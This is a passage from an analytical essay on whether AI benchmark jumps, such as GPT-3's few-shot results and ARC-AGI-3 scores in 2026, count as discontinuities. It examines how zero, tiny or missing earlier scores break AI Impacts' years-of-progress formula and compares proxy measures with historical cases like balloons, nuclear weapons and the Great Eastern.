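| GPT-2, second-smallest version | 345 million | Pattern training | 52.0 |
| GPT-3 family | 13 billion | In the prompt | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | Pattern training | 63.7 |
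| GPT-3 | 175 billion | In the prompt | 65.4 |
| ALBERT | 223 million | Pattern training | 71.8 |

Training method matters at least as much as model size here. The same ALBERT model scores 43 or 72 depending on how it trains on the examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, the standard technique when GPT-3 appeared, it scored below a prompted model of similar size. Someone who looked only at standard results would have concluded that small models could do little with 32 examples.

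The gap between ALBERT and GPT-3 is less certain. When Schick and Schütze drew two other random sets of 32 examples and used their original patterns, ALBERT averaged 63.2 and 67.6, one below GPT-3's average and one above it. They also chose ALBERT because it was the best model of its kind on SuperGLUE after training on the full labelled sets, so their choice relied on far more than 32 examples. A safe reading is that the two systems were about equal on these tasks.

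XLNet, a 2019 model that can accept longer inputs than ALBERT, was also tested with 32 solved examples in its prompt. It got 49.5 percent on RTE, about what guessing gives, and 60.4 percent after pattern training on the same examples. On the other inference task, it got 56.3 percent with the prompt and 88.7 percent after training. The passage questions couldn't be tested this way because 32 of them take up more than 10,000 tokens. XLNet had no few-shot score in 2019 because nobody had run the test.

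A 2019 model could therefore learn a good deal by training on 32 examples, but fairly little from seeing the same examples in its prompt. GPT-3's advance was mostly in prompting. It needed no training run for a new task, and it could write free text, while the pattern method depends on scoring a set of possible answers. Schick and Schütze left tasks that require generated text to future work.

### Was the ability "mostly absent" in GPT-2?

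The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual report on AI, expresses the widely shared view that GPT-3 could do tasks with "zero to few training examples" and that this behaviour was "mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2". The report gives no GPT-2 scores to support the comparison.

For few-shot prompting, "mostly absent" fits the little evidence available, which is a score of 4.1 percent on one test and two poor translation scores. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, described the model's performance without task training as far from usable in practice. For zero-shot prompting, "mostly absent" is too strong. GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA without task training and set records on Winograd schemas and LAMBADA, though the LAMBADA result is less surprising because language models are trained to predict words.

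The GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters is the closest in size to GPT-2. With 32 examples in the prompt, it got 77 percent on COPA, but only 51 percent on RTE and 53 percent on WiC. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50 percent. If GPT-2 performed similarly, its ability depended heavily on the task. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different text. The good COPA score also doesn't prove that the examples in the prompt helped.

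### Which earlier scores a calculation could use

Natural Questions offers the most direct comparison, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both tested on it with solved examples in the prompt. The earlier results on it all date from February 2019, as do those on CoQA without task training. The four sizes of GPT-2 share that date, and GPT-1's unlabelled curves give no figure for 2018. Neither test therefore meets AI Impacts' rule that a trend needs two earlier points.

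LAMBADA has a longer record of scores. The best accuracy was 59.2 percent in 2018, 63.2 with GPT-2 in 2019 and 68.0 with Turing-NLG in early 2020, but the rules about permitted answers changed. The 2018 system could choose only words that appeared in the passage, and GPT-2 reached 63.2 only after the researchers filtered out very common words. Without such restrictions, Radford and colleagues report 19 percent for earlier language models and 52.7 for GPT-2. The gain from 2018 to 2019 is therefore either 4 points or 34, depending on which pair of scores is used. All of these scores were obtained without solved examples in the prompt, so they give a trend for word prediction but not for learning from a prompt.

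The fairest record for few-shot learning is probably accuracy at a fixed number of labelled examples, by any method. It includes the systems people would have used in 2018 and 2019 with only 32 labels, so GPT-3 would get credit only for its gain over those systems, not for the whole distance from zero. To build this record, someone would have to train models from each year on the same small sets of examples, using only methods known at the time. The RoBERTa and GPT-2 results above come close, but they pair 2019 models with a 2020 training method, so they overstate what anyone could have achieved in 2019.

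## What happens to the calculation when earlier scores are zero, tiny or missing?

Until somebody builds such a record, the calculation has to use the scores researchers happened to publish. For new abilities, many earlier scores are zero, very small or missing, and each causes a different problem in the years-of-progress formula.

### A flat line at zero

Suppose the best system scores 0 percent on a test in one year, 0 percent in the next and 40 percent in the third. The past rate of progress is zero points a year, so the formula divides 40 by zero, which is undefined. As the past rate approaches zero, the result grows without limit. The 40-point gain equals 400 years of progress at a past rate of 0.1 points a year, and 4,000 years at 0.01.

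AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. The number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production, which by the group's measure was "infinitely many years of progress in one step". Every measure that starts at zero has a similar jump once. AI Impacts therefore leaves these jumps out of its count of discontinuities and treats them separately, a debatable choice, but offers no second formula for them. Where progress was flat beforehand, it calls its measure in years unhelpful and suggests judging whether a new technology "starts high" by its effect on society.

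Whether the earlier score is zero also depends on how broad the measure is. The first Xootr scooter raised the number of Xootrs from zero to one, but it only added one to the number of scooters. AI Impacts notes that broad measures rise from zero less often than narrow ones.

A zero on a test is also weaker evidence than a zero in a count of scooters. There were certainly no Xootr scooters before production began, but a model that gets every question wrong may still have had a small chance of getting each one right.

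An exponential trend fails at an earlier step. Something that grows by a fixed percentage from zero stays at zero, so no exponential curve starts there and rises, and the formula asks for the logarithm of zero, which does not exist. One repair is to put a small number in place of the zero. Take an invented test on which the best scores, a year apart, are 0, 4 and 30 percent. A linear trend puts the last score five and a half years ahead. The exponential result depends on the stand-in:

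| Number used instead of zero | Yearly log growth | Last score compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 5 months ahead |
| 0.1 | 3.69 | 5 months behind |
| 0.01 | 5.99 | 8 months behind |

The smaller the stand-in for a zero, the steeper the earlier trend appears and the less remarkable the next score looks. As the stand-in approaches zero, the result approaches twelve months behind trend whatever the new score is, because an almost infinitely steep trend would reach any score almost immediately. A zero can therefore make a later gain look infinitely large on a linear scale if it comes at the end of a flat stretch, or like no jump at all on a logarithmic scale if it comes at the start of a rise.

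### One lucky question

A tiny score avoids the division by zero but makes the rate depend on very few answers. On three-digit addition, the smallest of the eight models that Brown and colleagues tested scored 0.15 percent, or three right answers out of 2,000. The next three models, in order of size, got nine, six and eleven right. A model with a real success rate between about 0.03 and 0.44 percent could plausibly have got three right, so the differences between these models may be mostly chance.

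Chance matters more for an exponential trend than for a linear one. An increase from three right answers to nine is a log growth of 1.10. If the smallest model had got one more question right, the log growth would be 0.81, and if it had got one fewer, 1.50. One question in 2,000 can therefore lower the measured growth by about a quarter or raise it by more than a third. In a linear trend, the same one-question difference would change the gain from six answers to only five or seven.

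Guessing and formatting add further noise. A model that guesses on two-choice questions gets about half right without understanding them, and a model that understands them can get none right if it writes its answers in an unexpected format.

### A missing score

With only one earlier score, we can calculate the gain but not the earlier rate of progress to divide it by. For example, CoQA tests how well a model answers questions in a conversation about a text. GPT-2 scored 55 on it in February 2019, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 in May 2020 with no solved examples from other conversations. That is a gain of 26.5 points in fifteen months, but nobody published an exact score from before GPT-2 for a model without training on the task.

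Suppose somebody had tested GPT-1 when OpenAI released it in June 2018. If it had scored 45, GPT-3 would be about six months ahead of a linear trend. If it had scored 54, GPT-3 would be more than sixteen years ahead. Entering zero for the missing score, which treats an untested ability as absent, would put GPT-3 eleven months behind. The result depends on the missing score, which the two known scores don't limit to a narrow range.

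### GPT-3 on Natural Questions

Natural Questions, the set of factual questions, comes closest to allowing a calculation for few-shot learning. GPT-2 scored 4.1 percent and GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 5.3 times as high as their smallest model, which therefore scored about 0.77 percent.

The two earlier scores both date from February 2019, so to obtain a yearly rate somebody has to move the smallest model back. It matches GPT-1 in size, which suggests June 2018, eight months before GPT-2. The linear calculation is then

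(29.9 − 4.1) / ((4.1 − 0.77) / 8) − 15 = 47 months

which is 3.9 years ahead of trend. The exponential calculation is

ln(29.9 / 4.1) / (ln(5.3) / 8) − 15 = −5.5 months

so GPT-3 was nearly half a year late.

Treating the small model as a 2018 system is generous to 2018 in some ways. It had GPT-1's size but could read twice as much text at once, and it trained on the web pages that OpenAI had collected for GPT-2. On the other hand, that collection contains no links created after December 2017, so somebody could in principle have trained the same model early in 2018. Other dates are therefore as easy to defend as June:

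| Date given to the smallest model | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 7.1 years ahead | Half a month ahead |
| June 2018 | 3.9 years ahead | 5.5 months behind |
| October 2018 | 1.3 years ahead | 10 months behind |
| December 2018 | Half a month ahead | 13 months behind |

Moving the date by eleven months changes the linear result from seven years to almost nothing.

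The result also depends on the prompt. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 sample questions and answers, so GPT-3's few-shot score is the natural one to compare, and it gives a linear jump of nearly four years. The jump would be two and a half years with GPT-3's one-shot score of 23.0 percent, and ten months with its zero-shot score of 14.6 percent.

AI Impacts usually prefers an exponential in ambiguous cases, which would put GPT-3 behind trend. GPT-3 looks late only because the exponential curve starts at 4.1 percent, grows 5.3-fold every eight months, and reaches about 94 percent fifteen months later, in May 2020. Nobody could have expected that score when GPT-2 appeared. At that time, systems that looked up documents and picked out the answer got between 30 and 50 percent of such questions right.

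The linear trend is no easier to believe. The smallest model did worse than the simple 1.0 percent baseline, and Radford and colleagues remarked that language models begin to beat such baselines only when they are large enough. If so, the rise from 0.77 to 4.1 percent reflects GPT-2 becoming large enough to beat the baseline, and there is little reason to expect the next model to gain the same number of points in the same time.

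### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a much newer test, has tiny early scores, corrected scores and changing test conditions. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released it in March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so players must learn by trial and error what each move does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best AI systems first scored close to zero.

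In March, ARC Prize's paper on the test gave the best score as 0.37 percent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision in April gave it as 0.50 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 then got 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The scores that followed rose quickly:

| When | Model | Score (%) |
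|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

The July jump cannot be calculated from only the March score and the 30.16 percent reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), because one earlier score gives no rate of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent provides a second earlier score. The calculations below use the last day of March for the March score, following AI Impacts' rule for uncertain dates, and 3 July for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Opus 5 was about nine months ahead of a linear trend and less than one month ahead of an exponential trend. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol's date by a week changes the linear result by about a month.

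Another score could reduce the July jump further. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 7.8 percent as the previous record, but also reports that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models got around 20 percent. If that approximate figure counts as a record set in mid-July, Opus 5's lead over a linear trend falls from nine months to less than two.

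For Astra in September, the trend runs from March to 24 July. At the old linear rate, going from 30.16 to 62.7 percent would have taken 126 days. Astra took 41, so it was 85 days ahead. Against an exponential trend, it was about three weeks behind. That trend would have reached an impossible 130 percent by 3 September, so even a perfect score would have left Astra about a week behind.

The scores between March and July do not affect this calculation, because AI Impacts takes the rate from the first and last points of the chosen stretch. They matter only if the researcher chooses a shorter stretch because of them. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend after two surprisingly large gains in a row, but not after one. The steps to 7.8 and then to 30.16 percent might qualify. Astra was ten days behind the trend between those two scores (22 points in three weeks), even on a linear scale.

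#### What the revised score changes

Using 0.37 percent instead of 0.50 percent for March changes Astra's result by less than two days on either trend, but for the spring models it determines whether the calculation is possible.

If the first score was 0.37 percent, GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent was a new record. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called it the highest score recorded at the time. If the two scores came a month apart, the linear trend was 0.06 points a month, and Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent was nearly a year and a half ahead of it. If ARC Prize had never tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent would have been about ten years ahead, enough to count as a substantial discontinuity. If the first score was 0.50 percent, GPT-5.5 set no record, which leaves only one record before Opus 4.8 and no trend from which to calculate either lead.

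According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the private test has 55 games. If a score is the average over the games, the 0.06 points at issue are a thirtieth of one game, and a model that played one game perfectly and failed all the others would score 1.8 percent, more than Opus 4.8 did. One perfectly played game in March would have raised Opus 5's lead over the exponential trend from 25 days to 66.

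ARC Prize also changed the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting the model to pass information forward along with each move. It did not retest the six earlier models because it estimated the cost at $40,000. Some of the rise from under half a percent to 1.5 percent may therefore come from the prompt. With scores this low, helping a model solve even part of one game would noticeably raise its score.

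#### What the other set-up changes

The program that connects a model to the games also affects its score. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. Astra got 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter on the same day.

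A score of 99.9 percent is seven and a half months ahead of the linear trend in the standard scores, while 62.7 percent is under three months ahead. But the earlier scores came from the standard set-up, so the larger lead reflects both a new model and a new set-up. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize would need at least two earlier records from the Provider Adapter.

An earlier experiment indicates how much such settings can matter. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations and reported 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official score was 7.8 percent, from a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The two scores are not directly comparable because the higher one comes from the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3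 benchmark* (2026) claimed only a threefold gain, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so part of the difference probably comes from the choice of games. If the settings also roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the private games, it would have had over 20 percent early in July, and much of Opus 5's jump later that month would disappear.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody designed for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes scores harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is stricter about the Provider Adapter, which it describes as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. Chollet's rule makes sense for someone choosing a model, but measuring a trend also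 requires consistent settings, because each change starts a new series with no earlier scores.

Effort settings cause a similar problem within one set-up. They control how much a model reasons before it answers. Astra's results in the standard set-up, compared with the same linear trend, were:

| Reasoning effort | Score (%) | Days ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 85 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 72 |
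| High | 54.8 | 55 |
| Medium | 38.6 | −8 |

ARC Prize had little time, so it tested Opus 5 on these games only at High effort. Companies define their effort levels differently, so no exact match is possible, but comparing High with High would reduce Astra's lead from 85 days to 55. In the Provider Adapter, the same four levels gave scores between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, which are too close to the maximum to distinguish the levels.

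Companies may also have learned to prepare for the test. The Decoder pointed out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on a new test may stay near zero partly because its format is unfamiliar, and can then rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with the general rate of progress.

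### None out of 68

Some tests have so few questions that researchers report the number solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath tests of advanced mathematics, has a set of 68 Erdős problems, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models had solved none of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run.

The formula gives an infinite jump, since the earlier rate is zero. But a model that solves none of 68 problems may have had a small chance of solving each one and been unlucky. If the chance is *p* for every problem, and the attempts are independent, the probability of solving none of *n* problems is

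(1 − p)^n

The largest plausible *p* is usually taken to be the one that makes this probability 5 percent. When *p* is small, the expression is close to e^(−np), and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, zero successes in *n* trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/*n*. For 68 problems, that limit is 4.4 percent, or 4.3 percent if calculated exactly.

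Astra solved two of 68 problems, or 2.9 percent, which is within the range of true rates consistent with an earlier model's score of zero. A model with a true rate of 2.9 percent would solve none of the 68 about 13 percent of the time. If an earlier model and Astra were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would get both by chance about a quarter of the time. On these assumptions, the counts are weak evidence that Astra was better at such problems. The jump could be anything from nothing, if the earlier rate was near the top of its range, to infinite, if that rate was exactly zero.

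The rule is meant for problems sampled at random from a larger group, so it has limits when the problems are a fixed list that somebody chose. The 4.4 percent might describe what would happen if the same model tried the same 68 problems again, but it isn't a reliable guide to other problems in mathematics.

The rule of three also assumes that the problems are equally hard. If a model always solved two of the 68 problems and never solved the rest, its average rate would be 2.9 percent, but it would never score zero. Real problem sets fall between these extremes, with a few problems within a model's reach and many far beyond it. A score of zero is therefore stronger evidence of a low success rate than the rule implies, and Astra's two successes are better evidence of a real difference.

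If several earlier models all score zero, their combined attempts lower the upper limit by less than the rule implies. Five models attempting the same 68 problems would make 340 attempts, for which the rule gives an upper limit of 0.9 percent. But models trained on similar text tend to fail on the same problems, so those attempts provide much less information than attempts at 340 different problems.

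Running the earlier models many times on each problem would be more useful. If one of them failed a problem in all ten attempts, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its chance of solving that problem was at most about 26 percent. Repeated runs of Astra would likewise show whether it could solve its two problems reliably or had been lucky.

Earlier models sometimes score low on a test because its makers chose questions that were hard for models. In HellaSwag, a system picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, and the test's makers selected examples that were difficult for language models and easy for people. Low early scores on such a test partly reflect this selection, and flat scores near the floor do not show how fast models were improving before the test existed.

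### Which changes of scale help

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring progress on a different scale. The logarithm of the score gives the exponential trend. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. It stretches both ends of the scale, so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts for far more than going from 50 to 51. The logarithm of the error rate, which AI Impacts tried for AlexNet, stretches only the upper end. Here are the results for the four jumps above, in months ahead of trend, with the smallest GPT-2 model dated to June 2018:

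| Scale | GPT-3, Natural Questions | Opus 5, July | Astra, standard set-up | Astra, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 47 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Log of score | −5.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Logit | −4.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 5.2 |
| Log of error rate | 59 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 69 |

None of these jumps reaches the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Their sizes vary too much for a single number to summarize them usefully.

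Near the floor, the logit and the log of the score give almost the same result, because 1 − *p* is close to one. Both are undefined at zero, and both make the trend depend heavily on the first tiny score. The log of the error rate behaves like the plain score near the floor. It is defined at a score of zero, where the error rate is 100 percent, but it gives large jumps, as a linear trend does. Choosing among these scales for very low scores therefore amounts to choosing between a linear and an exponential trend.

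Near the top of the scale, the logit has the advantage that its trend cannot pass 100 percent, as an exponential trend in the score did for ARC-AGI-3. But the logit is as sensitive to small differences near 100 percent as near zero. In the Provider Adapter, Astra got 99.9 percent at High effort and 98.6 percent at maximum effort, and that 1.3-point difference cuts its lead from 5.2 months to three. The logit therefore suits tests whose scores are well away from both zero and 100 percent.

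Subtracting the score that guessing would give helps on multiple-choice tests, but only with a logarithmic scale. Suppose a two-choice test has yearly best scores of 52, 56 and 72 percent. On a log scale, the raw scores put the last one 2.4 years ahead of trend. Subtracting the 50 percent expected from guessing leaves 2, 6 and 22, which puts the last one only two months ahead, because the score above chance had already tripled the year before. With a linear trend, the subtraction changes nothing because the gains between scores stay the same.

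Subtracting a simple baseline can also show that there was no earlier trend. The smallest GPT-2 model scored about 0.2 points below the baseline on Natural Questions, so its score after subtraction is negative and has no logarithm. That is a reason not to use it as the start of a trend. Replacing it with a small positive number would reintroduce an arbitrary value.

Rescaling doesn't help when the earlier scores are all the same, because any formula converts equal scores into equal numbers. If every earlier model scored zero on a test, there is still no past rate of progress to divide by.

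## Can an older or broader measure stand in for the missing trend?

When a new ability has no earlier trend, a researcher can score the new system on a proxy, an older or broader measure that has one. If no good proxy exists, a related trend may still limit how fast the missing trend could have been rising. AI Impacts used both methods in its historical cases, and both are possible for GPT-3.

### Balloons and bombs

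Crewed balloon flight began in 1783, so balloon altitude records have no earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) uses a broader measure, the greatest height to which people had sent any object. A good throw takes a rock up about 25 metres. The researchers estimate that an exploding gunpowder store threw debris up about 2.5 kilometres in 1280, and that ancient kites may have reached one or two kilometres.

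On this measure, the jump came in 1784, when a balloon reached 4,000 metres, 1,032 years ahead of the earlier trend. The invention of the balloon was not itself a jump. Balloonists went from 24 metres to 2,700 in three and a half months, but most of their flights stayed below the height of the medieval debris. According to AI Impacts, the 1784 jump would still be large if the estimated rate of earlier progress were wrong by a factor of ten. This is barely true, since at ten times the rate the flight would be about 102 years ahead, and a large discontinuity requires a hundred.

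The best SuperGLUE score by any system is a broad measure with a history, but such a measure doesn't reflect a new method until that method beats the older ones. GPT-3's few-shot score was 17 points below the record, so it left the measure unchanged.

When a new method overtakes older ones, the jump can be large even if the new method improved gradually. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a summary of the AI Impacts investigation, describes such a jump in transatlantic travel. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. With that range, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane would have been about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The first non-stop flight came in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, and AI Impacts puts a military payload carried at that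 speed 351 years ahead of the trend. Someone who had followed aeroplanes as well as ships could have predicted the jump.

Nuclear weapons show how much the choice of proxy matters. Over about a thousand years, the energy explosives released per weight rose from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per weight as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates a jump of about 7,000 years on an exponential trend, and more than 3,000 years on the other trends it tried. With Grace's rounded figures, a linear trend gives about three million years. The size of the jump is very uncertain, but every estimate is far above the threshold for a large discontinuity.

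By contrast, it is unclear whether the first nuclear weapons provided more explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from a 1946 nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 with a share of the development cost. The comparison is rough because the nuclear figures cover more than the explosive material. AI Impacts did not have enough earlier prices to calculate a trend.

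### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship launched in 1858, was about six times the size of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* could not calculate the ship's lead directly because it had no long record of the world's largest ships. It did have a record of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship, going back to 1637.

The Navy's record limits the missing one. The world's largest ship was always at least as big as the Navy's largest, because the Navy's ships count too. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was the *Persia*, a liner only about 4 percent bigger than the Navy's largest. The world record had therefore started no lower than the Navy's and ended at nearly the same size, so it could not have grown much faster on average. In symbols, over a period of *T* years,

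yearly log growth of world record ≤ yearly log growth of Navy record + ln(1.04) / *T*

Over the two centuries of data, the last term is less than 0.02 percent a year, so using the Navy's rate gives roughly the smallest lead the *Great Eastern* could have had on an exponential trend.

That lead is 416 years in tonnage and 407 in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The tonnage figure implies that the Navy's largest ships had been growing by about 0.43 percent a year. They grew faster later on, so starting the trend at a later date gives a smaller lead. The Navy's records for 1804 and 1852 give a lead of about 210 years, and those for 1839 and 1852 give just under 120, both of which still count as large.

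The type of curve matters more than the stretch of data. The Navy's tonnage records also fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity in about 1869. This curve predicts ships of every size by then, so no ship launched in 1858, however large, could be more than about 11 years ahead of it. The equivalent limit for displacement is 13 years. But more than forty years passed before anyone built a ship with a greater gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) than the *Great Eastern*. The hyperbola soon failed as a forecast, but nobody in 1858 could have known that it would.

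Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the *Great Eastern* only about 40 years ahead in length. The 40 years seem to be the time that passed before somebody built a longer ship, in 1899, and the time competitors take to catch up can differ greatly from the lead over an earlier trend. Measuring length rather than tonnage does not explain the smaller figure. If ships keep the same proportions, tonnage grows with the cube of length, so on a log scale both the jump and the yearly growth are three times as large, and the lead in years stays the same.

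### When a proxy is informative

A jump on a proxy means more if people were already trying to improve that measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. Armies cared about the cost of explosive energy, and somewhat less about energy per weight, where the jump was enormous.

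The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918, was a jump on a measure that people were not trying to improve. Its shells rose 42 kilometres, 227 years ahead of the altitude trend, but Germany built it to frighten Parisians from a great distance. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the jump in altitude came more from a change in what an army wanted than from a sudden advance in technology.

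AI Impacts' wider collection fits this idea. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. But the researchers did not measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

A good proxy also has to track the ability in question. Energy per weight tracks how much damage one aircraft can do, but it is a poor guide to the cost of destroying a city. For GPT-3, a proxy therefore needs a history of people trying to improve scores on it, and evidence that models with better scores are also better at few-shot learning.

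### GPT-3 on Penn Treebank

Perplexity has the longest history of any candidate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text sets, WikiText and Penn Treebank. On Penn Treebank, which consists largely of newspaper articles, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5.

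Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, plotted earlier Penn Treebank results and estimated that GPT-3 was about one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. He called this a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one. It would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Barnett judged from a chart that GPT-3 was one to two years early, and that lead implies a rate of earlier progress. The natural logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.56 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were fifteen months apart. If Barnett's estimate is right, the old trend would have taken 27 to 39 months to produce that fall, so perplexity had been falling by about 16 to 22 percent a year. For GPT-3 to be ten years ahead, perplexity would have had to fall by only about 5 percent a year before it. The estimate could therefore be far off and GPT-3 would still not be a substantial discontinuity on this measure.

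Some of the fall in perplexity also comes from allowing training text from outside the benchmark. Most earlier systems had trained on Penn Treebank's own training portion, about a million words, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on far more text from elsewhere.

Perplexity clearly passes the test of effort, but its link to few-shot learning is less certain. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose essay *Scaling hypothesis* emphasises GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from prompts, objected that a perplexity trend does not show which abilities appear at which perplexity. Someone who extended the Penn Treebank trend in 2018 could have predicted a score of about 20 without knowing whether a model with that score could add three-digit numbers.

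Barnett replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to task performance, and that he expected sharp breaks in that relationship to be uncommon. He cited work on a Google chatbot in which human ratings of its replies improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. He accepted that arithmetic might be an exception.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tests the relationship on GPT-3 by plotting the eight GPT-3 models' benchmark scores against their prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) for eleven categories of task. It uses loss rather than model size because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text, which was inefficient for some sizes. The same amount of computation could have produced a better model, so scores plotted against size would not show the best achievable result.

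A curve fitted in this way can help predict the next model's score on a task where scores are already rising, but it helps much less where they are still near the floor. The same improvement in loss, from the 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, came with gains of 14 points on TriviaQA, 72 on three-digit addition and fewer than 4 on the first round of ANLI. Perplexity is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-3 was not far ahead in general language modelling, but weak evidence about any particular few-shot ability.

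### Size, computation and spending

Model size is easy to compare because most developers published it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. GPT-3 was about eight months ahead of an exponential trend through the two earlier models. If the trend starts with GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters in June 2018, the lead is about six months. A linear trend gives a lead of ten to fifteen years, but the exponential trend is much more believable because model sizes had been multiplying from one record to the next.

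Model size can show that OpenAI built a very large model somewhat earlier than others would have, but it is a poor measure of ability. The far smaller ALBERT roughly matched GPT-3 on several tasks after training on 32 examples.

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it reads. *Where is human level on text prediction GPTs task* cites a trend in which the computation used by the largest AI projects doubled every 3.4 months. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it would have needed about 117 times the computation if both had read the same amount of text. At the cited rate, that increase takes 23 months, which puts GPT-3 eight months ahead of the trend. If GPT-2 read a third as much text as GPT-3, the lead is fourteen months.

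Both figures probably overstate the lead, because the trend covers the largest projects in all of AI and GPT-2 was not one of them. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, had already used much more computation than GPT-2. GPT-3 may not have been ahead at all when compared with the record for the whole field.

Such a steep trend also makes it almost impossible to jump many years ahead. At this rate, a sudden ten-thousandfold increase in computation would equal less than four years of progress, and a ten-year jump would require an increase of about forty billion times. By this measure, no realistic project could count as a substantial discontinuity, whatever abilities its model had.

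Computation can help explain a fall in perplexity, though. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a given score about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly five to fourteen months). At that rate, the computation needed would have fallen to a little over a quarter of its earlier level in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and used nearly the same design, so most of its improvement probably came from scale.

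Spending is the hardest of the three to compare, because companies rarely publish what a model cost to train. *Where is human level on text prediction GPTs task* assumes a cost of about $5 million for GPT-3 but gives no earlier costs to calculate a trend from. A jump in spending shows that somebody decided to pay for more, as Brunel's backers did for the steamship *Great Eastern*, a financial failure. It can help explain why an advance in ability came early, but it doesn't measure the size of the advance.

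The same source shows how much a forecast can change depending on whether it extends the trend in spending or in cost. It estimates that predicting text as well as people do would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. If the computation used by the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, that would take about six years, until 2027. If developers instead waited for the cost to fall from $10 trillion to $1 billion, halving every 16 months, it would take until about 2038. The estimate is rough because its figure for human perplexity comes from a text set other than Penn Treebank.

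### Can a related trend limit few-shot progress?

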